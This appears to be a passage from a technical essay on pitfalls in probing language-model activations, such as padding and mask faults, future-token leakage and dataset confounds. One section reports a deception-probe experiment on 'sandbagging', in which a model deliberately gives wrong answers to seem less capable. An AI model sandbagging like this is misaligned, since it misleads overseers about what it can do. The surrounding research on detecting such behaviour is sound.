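Without padding, "I" and "The" tied for the highest logit at 27.25. With 7 padding tokens, a special token for audio had the highest logit at 25.25, and the next highest was 11.50, although the prompt contained no audio. The other 12 amounts of padding changed no logit by more than about 0.7. Prompts without an image had no such failure at any amount tried.

At first atbolsh couldn't tell whether the trigger was 7 padding tokens or a total length of 289. According to a later update, it was the total length, and the fault occurs only when the padded length is one more than a multiple of 32 (289 is 9 × 32 + 1). atbolsh suspected that the code for images assumes a certain alignment, perhaps in its attention mask or in how it places the image vectors. Google reproduced the fault and passed it to an internal team, but did not give a cause or a fix in its reply.

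One control would not detect an error that prompt length causes even without padding. atbolsh reported that the model processed the longer, unpadded prompt correctly in the batch, because its logits matched those from running it alone. But the prompt has 289 tokens in both runs, so both might have been wrong in the same way. Lengthening the question by one token and checking for a sudden change in the answer would help rule this out.

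atbolsh measured logits and did not save activations. But the model computes its logits from the last token's final vector, so that vector must have been wrong too. It is unknown at which layer the error begins, and hence which layers of a cache it would spoil.

### Testing whether padding changes the result

atbolsh's script needs little adaptation to test other models:

1. Run each text alone, without padding, and save the result as a reference.
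2. Add padding on the left. Extend every array that has one entry per token by the same amount, and check that the entries for the real text haven't changed.
3. Compute the position numbers from the mask, run the model again, and record the largest difference from the reference and whether the top token has changed.
4. Repeat this with many amounts of padding.
5. Put the padded text in a batch with a longer one. If the result matches that of the padded text alone, the other text isn't to blame. In atbolsh's case the largest change was 40.19 both ways.

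For a cache, the comparison should cover both the logits and the activations at the layer and token of interest. An error in an early token's vector can distort a probe's results on that token even if it barely affects the next-word prediction.

The differences are rarely exactly zero. Computers round each intermediate result, and a different array shape can change the order of the additions. A user named Optimox ran a Llama 3 model on 256 tokens, then on 257, and compared the outputs for the first 256. The causal mask should make these equal, but in one test only 2.4% of the values matched exactly. Running the same 256 tokens twice gave identical results. Someone replied that exact equality is a poor check.

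A sensible threshold depends on the model and its number format. atbolsh used bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which values near 27 are 0.125 apart, so a change of 0.5 is only four steps. According to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, rounding is a bigger problem in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny error can send a token to a different subnetwork. The noise can therefore be large for some tokens and negligible for others.

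A change of 40 is obvious against noise of 0.5, but a small, consistent shift could hide below that level and still be enough for a probe. Averaging helps here. For $N$ texts, the mean difference with $k$ padding tokens is

$$\bar d_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_i^{(k)} - h_i^{(0)} \right)$$

where $h_i^{(k)}$ is the activation of text $i$ with that much padding. Rounding errors that are unrelated from text to text shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ in this average. A shift that all the texts share does not shrink.

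The Gemma fault also shows how many padding amounts a test needs to try. atbolsh's list was 1 to 9, 15, 16, 63 and 64, which covers 13 of the 32 possible remainders. For a prompt of random length, that list would have caught the fault only 41% of the time. Trying every amount from 0 to 31 would always catch a fault that repeats every 32 tokens.

An existing cache can be checked with less computation by recomputing one text per batch on its own and comparing the result with the stored vector. The text should be one that was padded, which rules out the longest in the batch. The safest option is to cache each text in its own batch, which needs no padding but takes longer.

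All these tests compare a model with itself, so they can't reveal an error present in every run. For example, Charly21r proposed a fix for another Gemma 4 problem, in which turning off the `use_cache` setting corrupted attention and produced "garbage logits". That setting controls whether the model keeps its keys and values for generating further tokens. People who only want activations have little reason to keep the keys and values, and if they turned the setting off for both the padded and unpadded runs, the results could match and both be wrong.

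### Masks and start tokens in TransformerLens

TransformerLens handles some of this automatically. Its older interface, HookedTransformer, accepts an attention mask from the user, and builds one itself if the tokenizer is set to pad on the left or the run reuses stored keys and values. Otherwise it skips the mask to save time, which is safe with right padding. When there is a mask, HookedTransformer also uses it to correct absolute positions.

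In the TransformerLens source code, whether the library builds an attention mask depends on the tokenizer's padding setting, not on the tokens themselves. Suppose a researcher left-pads a token array with a separate tokenizer and passes it to a model whose own tokenizer has the default setting, right padding. The library builds no mask, so the model attends to the padding and the position numbers shift.

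Even a mask that TransformerLens builds misses padding in the middle of a row. Padding ends up there if someone pads questions on the right to equal length and then appends the answers.

TransformerLens also adds a start token by default, even for models that were trained without one, which moves every word one position later. Counting from 0, "dog" in "My dog is" is at position 1 without a start token and position 2 with one. A researcher who counts positions without the start token and then reads a cache that includes it gets "My" instead of "dog". If she wanted the first word, she gets the start token. Its vector is the same for every text because it has no earlier tokens to attend to, so a probe on it can do no better than guess. The opposite mismatch reads one token too late, so the vector may contain information about a word that the intended vector could not.

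The documentation traces most off-by-one errors to this default and advises turning it off for fragments of a longer prompt. Otherwise, a prompt split in two gets a second start token in the middle of the text. The default can cause a worse error when a tokenizer has no start token and the library substitutes another one. The 2026 change log in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* describes this for Qwen2.5-VL. The substitute marked the end of a speaker's turn, so the model treated the conversation as finished and generated nothing until the developers turned the default off.

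### What version 3.0 changed

Until 2026, TransformerLens had its own implementation of every model it supported. The guide *Migrating to TransformerLens 3* describes any difference from the Hugging Face version as "a latent source of bugs". Larson (2026) announced version 3.0 on 17 April in *TransformerLens 3.0*. This version keeps the original Hugging Face model and wraps it in an interface called TransformerBridge. A small adapter for each type of model specifies where the attention layers and other parts are.

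The developers test each adapter by comparing its output with that of the Hugging Face model it wraps. This catches mistakes in the wrapper but not faults in the original model, because those affect both outputs. In *Feat/gemma4 adapters*, huseyincavusbi proposed an adapter for the Gemma 4 family, including the 12B model, that leaves attention to Hugging Face's code. During the review, a maintainer noticed that the 31B model was producing loops such as "image image image", and asked for the same test on the original. The wrapper was at fault if only the wrapped model looped, but if both did, the maintainer would attribute the looping to the generation settings.

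Nobody has tested whether the wrapper inherits the fault atbolsh encountered. Hugging Face offers several implementations of attention, and atbolsh used one called SDPA. TransformerBridge normally selects a slower one, called "eager", that exposes the attention weights. Using eager could avoid the error if it lies in SDPA, but probably wouldn't if it lies in how the model places the image vectors.

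The new version also handles padding differently. According to its source code, TransformerLens' wrapper builds a mask and computes position numbers for a list of two or more strings, but not for a ready-made array of tokens. If the user supplies a mask with the array, the wrapper passes it on but leaves the position numbers to the Hugging Face model, which should recreate wangkuiyi's problem in GPT-2. The older interface would have corrected the numbers here, and would have built a mask for an array if the tokenizer was set to left padding. Yet the TransformerLens migration guide lists the commands for running a model and caching its activations among those that "work identically". Anyone who caches left-padded arrays should compare a few vectors before and after switching.

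Tools built on TransformerLens can have problems of their own. The circuit-tracer library replaces a model's feed-forward layers with more interpretable approximations, so that researchers can trace how features influence one another. In *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, the user louislichen describes how Llama-3.1-8B gave different results for batches and single prompts in TransformerLens. louislichen avoided this with a proposed fix for left padding, but the discrepancy came back in circuit-tracer's replacement model. louislichen suspected that the replacement model changes the padding or mask settings, which is plausible, since Llama's rotary positions should tolerate a uniform shift.

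### Whether these faults have produced false findings

None of these reports names a published finding that its fault made false, though such faults are easy to miss in a cache.

The GPT-2 position error seems most likely to produce a false positive. GPT-2 is a common subject of interpretability research, and caching each class separately would turn the error into a nearly perfect cue to the class. The Gemma fault is more likely to add noise. If each class went into one batch, and every remainder were equally likely, exactly one of the two batches would have a bad length about 6% of the time. With many mixed batches, the spoiled vectors would be spread over both classes and would usually make a probe perform worse.

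## Activations that contain text from after the moment of prediction

Researchers often want to know what a model has worked out partway through a text, such as whether it has settled on an answer before writing it. The activation they read should contain no information from later in the text. Such information can enter through a computation leak, where a token's vector depends on words that follow it, or a selection leak, where the researcher reads a token that comes after the answer.

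### Why one pass over a whole text is usually safe

A chat model generates its response one token at a time. To cache the activations, researchers usually run the finished response through the model in a single pass, which is much faster. With a causal mask, both methods give the same activations, apart from rounding differences.

Software applies the causal mask by adding $-\infty$ to the attention score of every later token, which gives those tokens zero weight because $e^{-\infty} = 0$. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026) treats this as the step that resolves "future leakage" in attention.

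But attention is not always the only part of a model that mixes tokens. Some models also average blocks of tokens or carry a running state through the text, and the attention mask has no effect on those parts. *Attention is Just Another Name for Coupling* (2026) proves that later tokens cannot affect earlier outputs in a design that summarises the text in blocks of $P$ tokens. Counting from 0, token $t$ lies in block $\lfloor t/P \rfloor$, and it receives only the summary of the block before. The last token of that earlier block is at

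$$P\lfloor t/P \rfloor - 1 \;=\; t - (t \bmod P) - 1 \;\le\; t - 1$$

When tokens are summarized in blocks of four, token 5 receives a summary of tokens 0 to 3. If the code used token 5's own block by mistake, the summary would include tokens 6 and 7, even with a correct attention mask.

### Encoders, images and packed documents

BERT has no causal mask, so its vector for "rain" differs between "It will rain in the morning" and "It will rain in the Sahara". This is harmless if the claim is about complete sentences, such as whether BERT represents parts of speech, but it is a leak if the claim is about what BERT could infer from the text up to and including "rain". To test that claim, the researcher would have to run BERT on "It will rain" alone, which may be an unusual input for a model trained on longer passages.

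Some models that accept images use causal attention for text but let image patches attend to one another in both directions. The vector for the top-left patch can then contain information about the bottom-right one. Text after the image is unaffected, because the whole image comes before it. This is a problem only for claims about individual patches, such as the claim that a patch's own content is enough for the model to identify an object.

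Packing can also let text from other documents affect an activation. To avoid padding, training code often joins several short documents into one row, with an end-of-text token between them. An ordinary causal mask then lets tokens in each document attend to all the earlier documents in the row. Although this text comes before the moment of prediction, the model would not have it in normal use.

Packing can create a strong label leak if the researcher packs each class separately, because a document's neighbours then share its label. Suppose a weak cue, such as a slightly formal tone, separates the class means by half a standard deviation. By the formula given earlier for text length, that cue alone has an AUROC of 0.64. If a probe could use the average of the cue over five independent documents from the same class, the gap in standard deviations would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$ and the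 AUROC would be 0.79. With ten documents it would be 0.87. Real activations won't contain such a clean average, but the leak would still inflate the AUROC. Researchers can prevent it by masking attention between documents and restarting position numbers at each boundary.

### Errors in the code

Many models use a sliding window in some layers, so each token attends only to the most recent $W$ tokens. *Fix mask slicing for models with HybridCache* (Cyrilvallez, 2025), merged on 28 January 2025, corrected how Hugging Face's library cut the attention mask to fit this window. The cut was wrong whenever a text was longer than the window, and with padding the models generated garbage. According to the discussion of the fix, Gemma 2 and Cohere's models needed it.

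A mask has one column per token, so if the code keeps the wrong columns, it applies each token's rule to some other token. That could in principle hide real tokens or expose padding or later text. Cyrilvallez described garbage output and did not mention later text, so the case shows that window masks can be wrong, but not that this one exposed later text.

In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied two other models with a clear leak of this kind, Zamba2-1.2B and Nemotron-H-8B. Both combine attention with state-space layers, which process a text in chunks and pass a running state from each chunk to the next. In Hugging Face's code for both models, the step that combines the chunks summed them along the wrong axis, so a chunk's starting state could include information from later chunks.

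Zamba2 processes text in chunks of 256 tokens. When Kim and colleagues changed token 400 in a 512-token text, the logits changed from token 256 onwards, by up to 0.011 at tokens before the edit. Nemotron-H uses chunks of 128 tokens. Changing the last token had no effect on the outputs at earlier tokens in texts of up to 128 tokens, but changed them by as much as 0.74 in a text of 192 tokens. When Kim and colleagues replaced the faulty lines of code with the correct version from a related model, the differences fell to exactly zero.

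The faulty lines are identical in the two models, so this is one error that someone copied. It affects the code that runs when certain optional GPU software is missing, as it is on any ordinary processor. Kim and colleagues could not test the GPU version, so a cache made on a laptop might contain the leak while one made from the same model on a GPU server does not. They also did not train any probes, and it is unknown how much a probe could gain from the leak.

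Checking the attention mask would not have found the fault, because the mask was correct. To test this more widely, Kim and colleagues planted 192 leaks in eight models, each in a layer's output. Inspecting the masks caught none of them, which is unsurprising because the masks were unchanged. Two of the eight models have no attention mask at all, so a researcher who relies on checking masks has no way to check those models.

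### Testing with different later text

A more reliable test is to change the later text and see whether earlier activations move:

1. Choose a text that is longer than any chunk or window in the model and at least as long as the longest text in the dataset. Pick a token $t$ well before the end.
2. Run the text twice without changing it. The largest difference between the two runs is the noise level.
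3. Replace every token after $t$ with a different one, keep the length the same, and run the text again.
4. Compare the activations at all tokens up to $t$, at every layer. No difference should exceed the noise.
5. Check that the activations after $t$ did change.
6. Repeat this for several values of $t$, including some just past a chunk or window boundary.

If $\tilde x$ is the altered text, step 4 computes

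$$\delta_t^{(\ell)} = \max_{i \le t} \left\lVert h_i^{(\ell)}(x) - h_i^{(\ell)}(\tilde x) \right\rVert_\infty$$

where the double bars with $\infty$ stand for the largest change in any single number of the vector. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) describes a version of this test for logits, with a repeated run to measure noise and a tolerance of $10^{-5}$. Kim and colleagues change only the last token but record every layer, so the first layer with a difference shows where the fault is. A test on logits alone caught just as many of their planted leaks, but could not locate them.

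Replacing a token keeps the length the same, which avoids the rounding differences that Optimox saw after adding one. When Kim and colleagues replaced a later token, the earlier activations in correct models usually matched exactly, but Jamba and Granite showed differences of about $10^{-5}$. To check whether these were real leaks, Kim and colleagues varied the size of the change to the later token. The differences in Jamba and Granite stayed about the same, which suggests rounding, while Zamba2's grew about 300-fold.

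Steps 1 and 5 guard against false passes. Kim and colleagues first ran their test on texts of 48 tokens, which fit inside one chunk, so the test could not have revealed the fault in Zamba2. They also found three Falcon-H1 models that seemed to pass perfectly. For unknown reasons, these models, as loaded, gave the same output whatever the input, so changing the later text could not have affected anything.

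Replacing words doesn't change how many there are, so the test would miss the information about length that visible left padding gives to early tokens. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) adds a check that would catch this by running the text up to $t$ by itself and comparing the results. The input's shape changes, so the comparison needs some tolerance for rounding. For a packed row, the researcher should also replace the documents before the one of interest, since changing only later text would miss leakage from them.

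### Reading a token after the answer

A cache can pass all these tests and still give a misleading result if the researcher reads an activation from too late in the text. For example, a model might write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", and a researcher might read the last token's vector to find out whether the model had decided on Hartford in advance. Even if the cached vector is correct, the last token can attend to "Hartford" earlier in the text, so finding Hartford in the vector would not show that the model had decided on it in advance.

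This leakage is easy to overlook when labels come from the end of a text. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle in which it combines six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out its moves, including when it gives up on a path and goes back. They labelled tokens throughout each solution by whether the final answer was correct. Probes did better than chance early on, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end.

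By the time the value reaches 0.94, the solution already contains most of the evidence, so this value doesn't show that the model could foresee its success. The early values are more relevant to that question. Nwadike and colleagues plotted the whole curve and used a second label that depends only on the current state of the puzzle, namely whether the target is still within reach without going back.

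A subtler problem is that the curve measures progress as a fraction of the solution's length, which nobody knows while the model is still writing. If correct solutions averaged 100 tokens and incorrect ones 200, the halfway point would be token 50 for correct solutions and token 100 for incorrect ones, and a probe could separate them partly by position. Nwadike and colleagues got a very similar curve when they left out solutions that went back more than eight times. That should narrow the range of lengths, but it doesn't make the two groups equally long.

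Position can be a powerful cue. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines methods that use a model's internal signals to detect objects that its caption mentions but the image does not contain. Scoring each object by how far into the caption it first appears did about as well as these methods, and was the best or second-best method for some models. An object's position is already known as the model writes, so using it is not a selection leak. But the result suggests how much a probe could gain if the researcher's way of choosing tokens gave the two classes different positions.

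### How Orgad and colleagues located the answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to detect whether a model's answer was wrong. Earlier work had mostly used activations from the last token of the prompt or response. Orgad, Toker and colleagues found that probes usually worked better on the "exact answer" tokens, such as "Hartford" in the sentence above. The table gives the AUROC for two chat models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences where the model must decide which of two people a pronoun refers to (Winobias), and mathematics problems.

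| Token the probe reads | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, Winobias | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| End of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| End of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The claim is about checking an answer that the model has already written, so reading the answer itself is legitimate, but the method used to find it matters. According to the paper's appendix, simple rules found the answer when there was a fixed set of possible answers. For open questions, software first searched the response for the reference answer and, if it was there, took it as the exact answer. Otherwise, Mistral-7b-Instruct extracted the answer, with up to five attempts.

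A response generally counted as correct if it contained the reference answer before any wrong alternative. So on open questions the software located correct answers by matching the reference, while a language model located most of the wrong ones. The choice of token therefore depended on the label, which is a possible selection leak.

Using two methods to locate the answer would raise the scores only if they tend to stop at different tokens. For example, the search for "Hartford" in "Hartford, Connecticut" stops at the city, but the language model might include the state when a wrong response says "New Haven, Connecticut". A probe could then classify some of these responses correctly by distinguishing cities from states.

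Orgad and colleagues wrote that they chose this procedure for efficiency, and that a language model could extract every answer regardless of correctness. They kept only questions with a valid extraction, so that a failed extraction could not reveal that an answer was wrong. This filter doesn't address differences in where the extracted answer stops. In a trial with 1,000 TriviaQA examples, the models extracted the answers from their own responses 95% to 99% of the time. A procedure that ignores the label was therefore practical, but they did not report how well the probes performed with it.

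The main finding probably doesn't depend on this. Winobias has only two possible answers per sentence, so the simple rules should apply there, and the exact answer still beat the end of the response by 0.10 for Mistral and 0.07 for Llama 3. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 gained only 0.02, which would be surprising if the procedure leaked much information. Mistral's gain of 0.14 on TriviaQA is harder to interpret without a rerun that locates every answer the same way.

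Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, object that locating the exact answer in a response requires knowing the correct answer, which is a "chicken-and-egg problem" for a detector. This is true of searching the response for the reference answer, but not of extracting the answer with a language model, which they consider resource-intensive. They instead read the last token of the response's first sentence, and found that it consistently worked better than the last token of the whole response. They attribute this to the repetition and drift common near the end of a response. Their rule treats correct and incorrect responses alike, and a detector could apply it when deployed.

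### Averaging over the whole response

Averaging activations over a whole response removes the need to choose a token, but it includes activations from after the model has stated its answer. If a 100-token response states its answer at token 20, then 81 of the 100 vectors come from the answer or from text after it, so the average can't support a claim about what the model had decided before answering. The average also depends on the response's format, much as an average that includes padding depends on the response's length.

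In September 2026 a researcher tested how much averaging matters for probes meant to detect deception, after getting a strange result with data from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The researcher had trained probes on honest and deceptive role-playing dialogues and tested them on "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers to appear less capable. The AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models, so the probes usually scored honest responses as more deceptive than sandbagged ones.

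One possible explanation was a difference in format. The role-playing responses were free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses were answers to multiple-choice questions, with reasoning and special tags. Averaging over a whole response might make a probe sensitive to that difference. To test this, the researcher replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed template, "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the answer from the original response.

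The researcher then trained two probes on 287 role-playing examples, using activations from a layer about a quarter of the way through the model. One probe used the average over the whole response, and the other used the average over its last four tokens. Early trials on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had guided the design, and the Llama trial had led to the choice of four tokens. The researcher fixed the protocol before running the main test on a third model, Llama-3.2-3B. The test set had 912 examples, each in both versions:

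| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit raised one score and lowered the other. The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval of 0.350 to 0.448. Someone who tried only whole-response averaging might have concluded that the template partly repairs the probe, while someone who tried only the last four tokens would have concluded the opposite.

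Neither probe is a useful detector. With the template, both still tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The best of the four results, 0.577, is only slightly better than guessing.

The experiment doesn't show that format caused the original reversal, because the template removes the tags and the reasoning, shortens the response and moves the answer near the end, all at the same time. In the early trials, removing just the tags made little difference to the whole-response result. The template also deletes the reasoning used to judge whether a response was deceptive, but keeps the label. The templated examples differ only in their prompts and selected answers, so any ranking the probes achieve must come from those.

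The result may also not generalize, because the researcher tried only one template and ran the main test on only one model, from the same family as one of the two in the early trials. In Gemma, the template barely changed the whole-response score. The interval accounts for variation in the test examples but not in the probes, which might differ if trained on other data. A score based only on which dataset a question came from had an AUROC of 0.946. The same pattern of results appeared within each dataset, but some groups had as few as 21 examples, so the source of the questions could still contribute to the result.

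After the main test, the researcher found that the code had misformatted some training examples. These examples contained the beginning of an assistant's reply, and the code had started a new message instead of continuing that reply, which changes the model's activations. After the fix, the template raised the whole-response AUROC from 0.218 to 0.419 and lowered the last-four-token AUROC from 0.570 to 0.376. The fix reduced the difference between these two changes only from 0.400 to 0.395, so the error does not explain the result.

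### Reading before any reasoning

The simplest way to keep the answer out of an activation is to read the activation before the model writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this to test whether models decide on an answer before they reason about it. They gave five models yes-or-no questions in prompts that ended with "Let's think step by step:", and read the activation at the final colon. The label was the answer the model eventually gave, correct or not. The probe was the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" on 500 training examples, and they tested it on another 500.

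| Task | Lowest AUROC of the five models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 0.808 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 |

If the model's code is correct, no later text can contribute to these scores. The activation also always comes from the same colon, whatever the answer turns out to be, so the choice of token carries no information about the answer. The scores may still be slightly too high, because Cox and colleagues seem to have chosen the best layer for each model by its score on the test examples.

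Probes scored lowest on logical deduction, which the paper attributes to reasoning having helped most on that task. If a model works out its answer while reasoning, the answer can't be in the activations beforehand. This explanation fits the differences between tasks, but not those between models. Gemma 2 9B gained more from reasoning on logical deduction than any other model, going from 65.4% to 89.6% correct, yet its probe had the highest score on that task, 0.878.

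Even when a probe uses early activations, it is unclear what the probe has detected. A question that contains an obvious anachronism may produce an activation for "anachronistic", which would predict the answer even if the model had not yet decided anything. Cox and colleagues largely accept this interpretation and suggest that the probes detect general concepts, such as implausibility, that determine the answer in context.

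The paper tested whether the direction affects the answer by adding it to the model's activations while the model was writing, and this often reversed the answer. But the intervention covered every token after the prompt, including those where the model states its answer. The paper acknowledges that some of the effect could come from pushing the model towards "yes" or "no" at that last step, rather than from changing a decision it had made before reasoning. Stopping the intervention just before the final answer would separate the two explanations.

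## Probes for types of reasoning that may have learned the source dataset

An activation read before the model writes anything doesn't depend on the written answer, but it still depends on the question. If each label comes from a different dataset, anything that distinguishes the datasets also predicts the label. This leak is hard to avoid when researchers build a study from existing benchmarks, because a benchmark usually covers one kind of task in one format.

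Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, built such a study on purpose. They asked whether a high probe score shows that a model represents three types of reasoning separately. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of some observations. One benchmark supplied 250 questions for each type:

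| Type | Benchmark | Task | Options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | LogiQA 2.0 | Logic problems about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| Induction | ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abduction | αNLI | Choosing the better explanation of two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

Sahoo and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model, with its "thinking" mode turned off. They put every question into the same prompt template, read the activation at the last token of the prompt, and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the type of reasoning. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32, where the three types formed cleanly separated clusters.

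Sahoo and colleagues then looked for other explanations of this result. A probe for the source dataset also had an accuracy of 100%. Leaving out αNLI, so that every question had four options, barely lowered the score. Finally, they fitted a regression that predicts each activation from three "format features" (the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response), subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on what remained. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the separation was "entirely a task-format artifact".

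The suspicion is reasonable, but these checks can't confirm it. The source probe had to match the original probe because sorting this study's questions by source or by type of reasoning gives the same three groups. The regression has a similar problem.

### Why accuracy had to fall to chance

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, one that depends on a question's format and one that depends on the reasoning it needs. Take two deductive questions from LogiQA and two inductive ones from ARC:

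| Question | Format number | Reasoning number | Format after regression | Reasoning after regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA, first | 9 | 6 | −1 | +1 |
| LogiQA, second | 11 | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| ARC, first | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| ARC, second | 3 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The best prediction of an activation from its source is the average for that source, which is (10, 5) for LogiQA and (2, 1) for ARC. Subtracting these averages gives the last two columns, where the two datasets are identical. The regression removed the difference of 8 in format, as intended, but also the difference of 4 in reasoning. The original probe's accuracy would have fallen in the same way if the format numbers had been equal from the start and the probe had relied on reasoning alone.

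With real activations, the remaining vectors still vary, but their average within each source is zero. Because each source is also a label, their average within each label is zero too. Adding the number of options changes nothing, since the source already determines it. Adding response length removes more variation without restoring the differences between averages.

*LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing a concept from activations, proves that a linear probe is useless in this situation. Let the probe's scores be $Wh + b$, and let $L$ be a convex loss, such as the one that logistic regression minimises. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every activation by the average for its label can't increase the expected loss:

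$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Wh + b,\, Z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(W\,\mathbb{E}[h \mid Z] + b,\, Z)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[L(W\mu + b,\, Z)\big]$$

The last step holds because all the labels have the same average, $\mu$. The right-hand side is the loss from giving every question the same scores, so no linear probe can do better than that. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that a probe scoring at chance on the data used for the erasure is no evidence that the erasure method worked, because the method guarantees that result.

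The guarantee is not quite exact here, for two reasons. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks predictions slightly and so leaves a trace of the original differences. They also scored the probe by cross-validation, training it on four fifths of the questions and testing it on the rest, while the proof applies to the data as a whole.

Cross-validation can even push the score below chance. In the example, the first LogiQA question is at (−1, +1) after the regression. When it is held out, the only LogiQA question left for training is at (+1, −1), and the ARC average is (0, 0). The held-out question is closer to the ARC average, so a classifier that picks the nearest average misclassifies it. The same happens with each of the other three questions, so the accuracy is 0%.

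Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) found this bias in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, when they predicted people's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. Regressing out brain size over the whole dataset made the predictions worse than they should have been, and in some scenarios significantly worse than chance. Fitting the regression separately within each training set removed the bias. This would not help the reasoning probe, because the regression would still remove every difference between the labels' averages in the training data.

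### When source and label overlap only partly

Regression can be useful when source and label don't coincide. Suppose that there are two sources and two types of reasoning, all equally common, and that the effects of source and reasoning on the activations simply add up. If $r$ is the correlation between source and type, and $a$ is the difference in average activation due to reasoning, then regressing out the source leaves a difference between the types of

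$$a\,(1 - r^2)$$

| Share of each type from its main source | Correlation $r$ | Reasoning difference left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 19% |
| 100% | 1 | 0% |

Regressing on both source and type, then subtracting only the part due to source, would preserve all of $a$ in the first three rows. In the last row, source and type are identical, so the regression cannot determine how much of the difference is due to each.

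He and colleagues prove a related result for any edit to the activations. If a label and an unwanted attribute are associated, an edit that makes the average activation the same for every value of the attribute across the whole dataset must either destroy the linear signal for the label or leave a linear signal for the attribute among examples with the same label. In their chest X-ray example, patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have a chest tube. Erasing the tube with LEACE made the collapsed lung harder to detect, yet tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative method erases differences only within each diagnosis and recovered most of the lost accuracy. It needs patients with and without tubes in each diagnosis group, so the equivalent for reasoning would need more than one source dataset for each type of reasoning.

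*Confound-leakage* (2022) shows that regression can also make a score too high, turning weak or absent effects into nearly perfect predictions when a nonlinear classifier follows it. For example, suppose a feature takes only the values 0 and 1, and the regression subtracts 0.03 from it in one group. The values −0.03 and 0.97 then occur only in that group, so a decision tree can use them to identify it. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) checks for this by shuffling the features before the regression and testing whether the classifier still beats chance. The risk is greatest when the unwanted variable is closely tied to the label, and it grows with the number of features. A linear probe is less vulnerable, but researchers who follow a regression with a neural network should run this check.

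Biologists faced the same problem in studies of gene activity. For *Randomization in Laboratory Procedure Is Key to Obtaining Reproducible Microarray Results*, Yang, Harrington and colleagues (2008) had the same 16 samples, from four strains of mice, measured five times at four laboratories. In three of the runs, between 285 and 426 genes appeared to differ between strains. In the other two, where some strains were processed on different days, the numbers were 6,362 and 5,361. Yang and colleagues write that when the batch coincides with the factor of interest, nobody can separate their effects afterwards. They recommend randomising the order of processing. *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* describes a comparison of Europeans and Asians in which most of the European data was two years older. This gap probably produced more than 4,000 apparent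 genetic differences in activity.

### How much the other evidence shows

One of the checks on format seems to contain an error. Sahoo and colleagues trained a classifier on the number of options alone and report an accuracy of 33.3%, the same as guessing. The accuracy should have been two thirds. Questions with two options always come from αNLI, which gives 250 correct predictions. Questions with four options are equally likely to come from LogiQA or ARC, so always guessing one of these gives 250 more, for a total of 500 out of 750. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear. It doesn't affect the main regression, where the source already provides this information, but the number of options predicts the label far better than the reported result suggests.

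A weakness in the labels provides a better argument for their conclusion. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that ARC questions may need a mix of reasoning types. If the probe had learned to recognise induction, its predictions should therefore differ from the labels on some of these questions. Instead, they matched every label, as expected if the probe had learned to recognise the dataset. The strength of this argument depends on how many questions have the wrong label, which Sahoo and colleagues did not measure.

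They also compared the model's written reasoning with a short description of each type. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, and they took this to mean that the model reasons in much the same way on all three tasks. But if the figure covers all 750 responses, it is about five standard errors above chance, so the reasoning may differ between tasks, although the matches could also come from shared subject matter. The comparison is crude because it uses the similarity between the model's activations for a response and for a hand-written description.

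The last piece of evidence is a steering experiment. Sahoo and colleagues took questions that the model had got wrong and added the difference between two types' average activations at layer 32. The model then got 40.0% of the questions right, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions of the same size. Of the 20 random directions, 5 did at least as well, giving

$$p = \frac{5 + 1}{20 + 1} \approx 0.286$$

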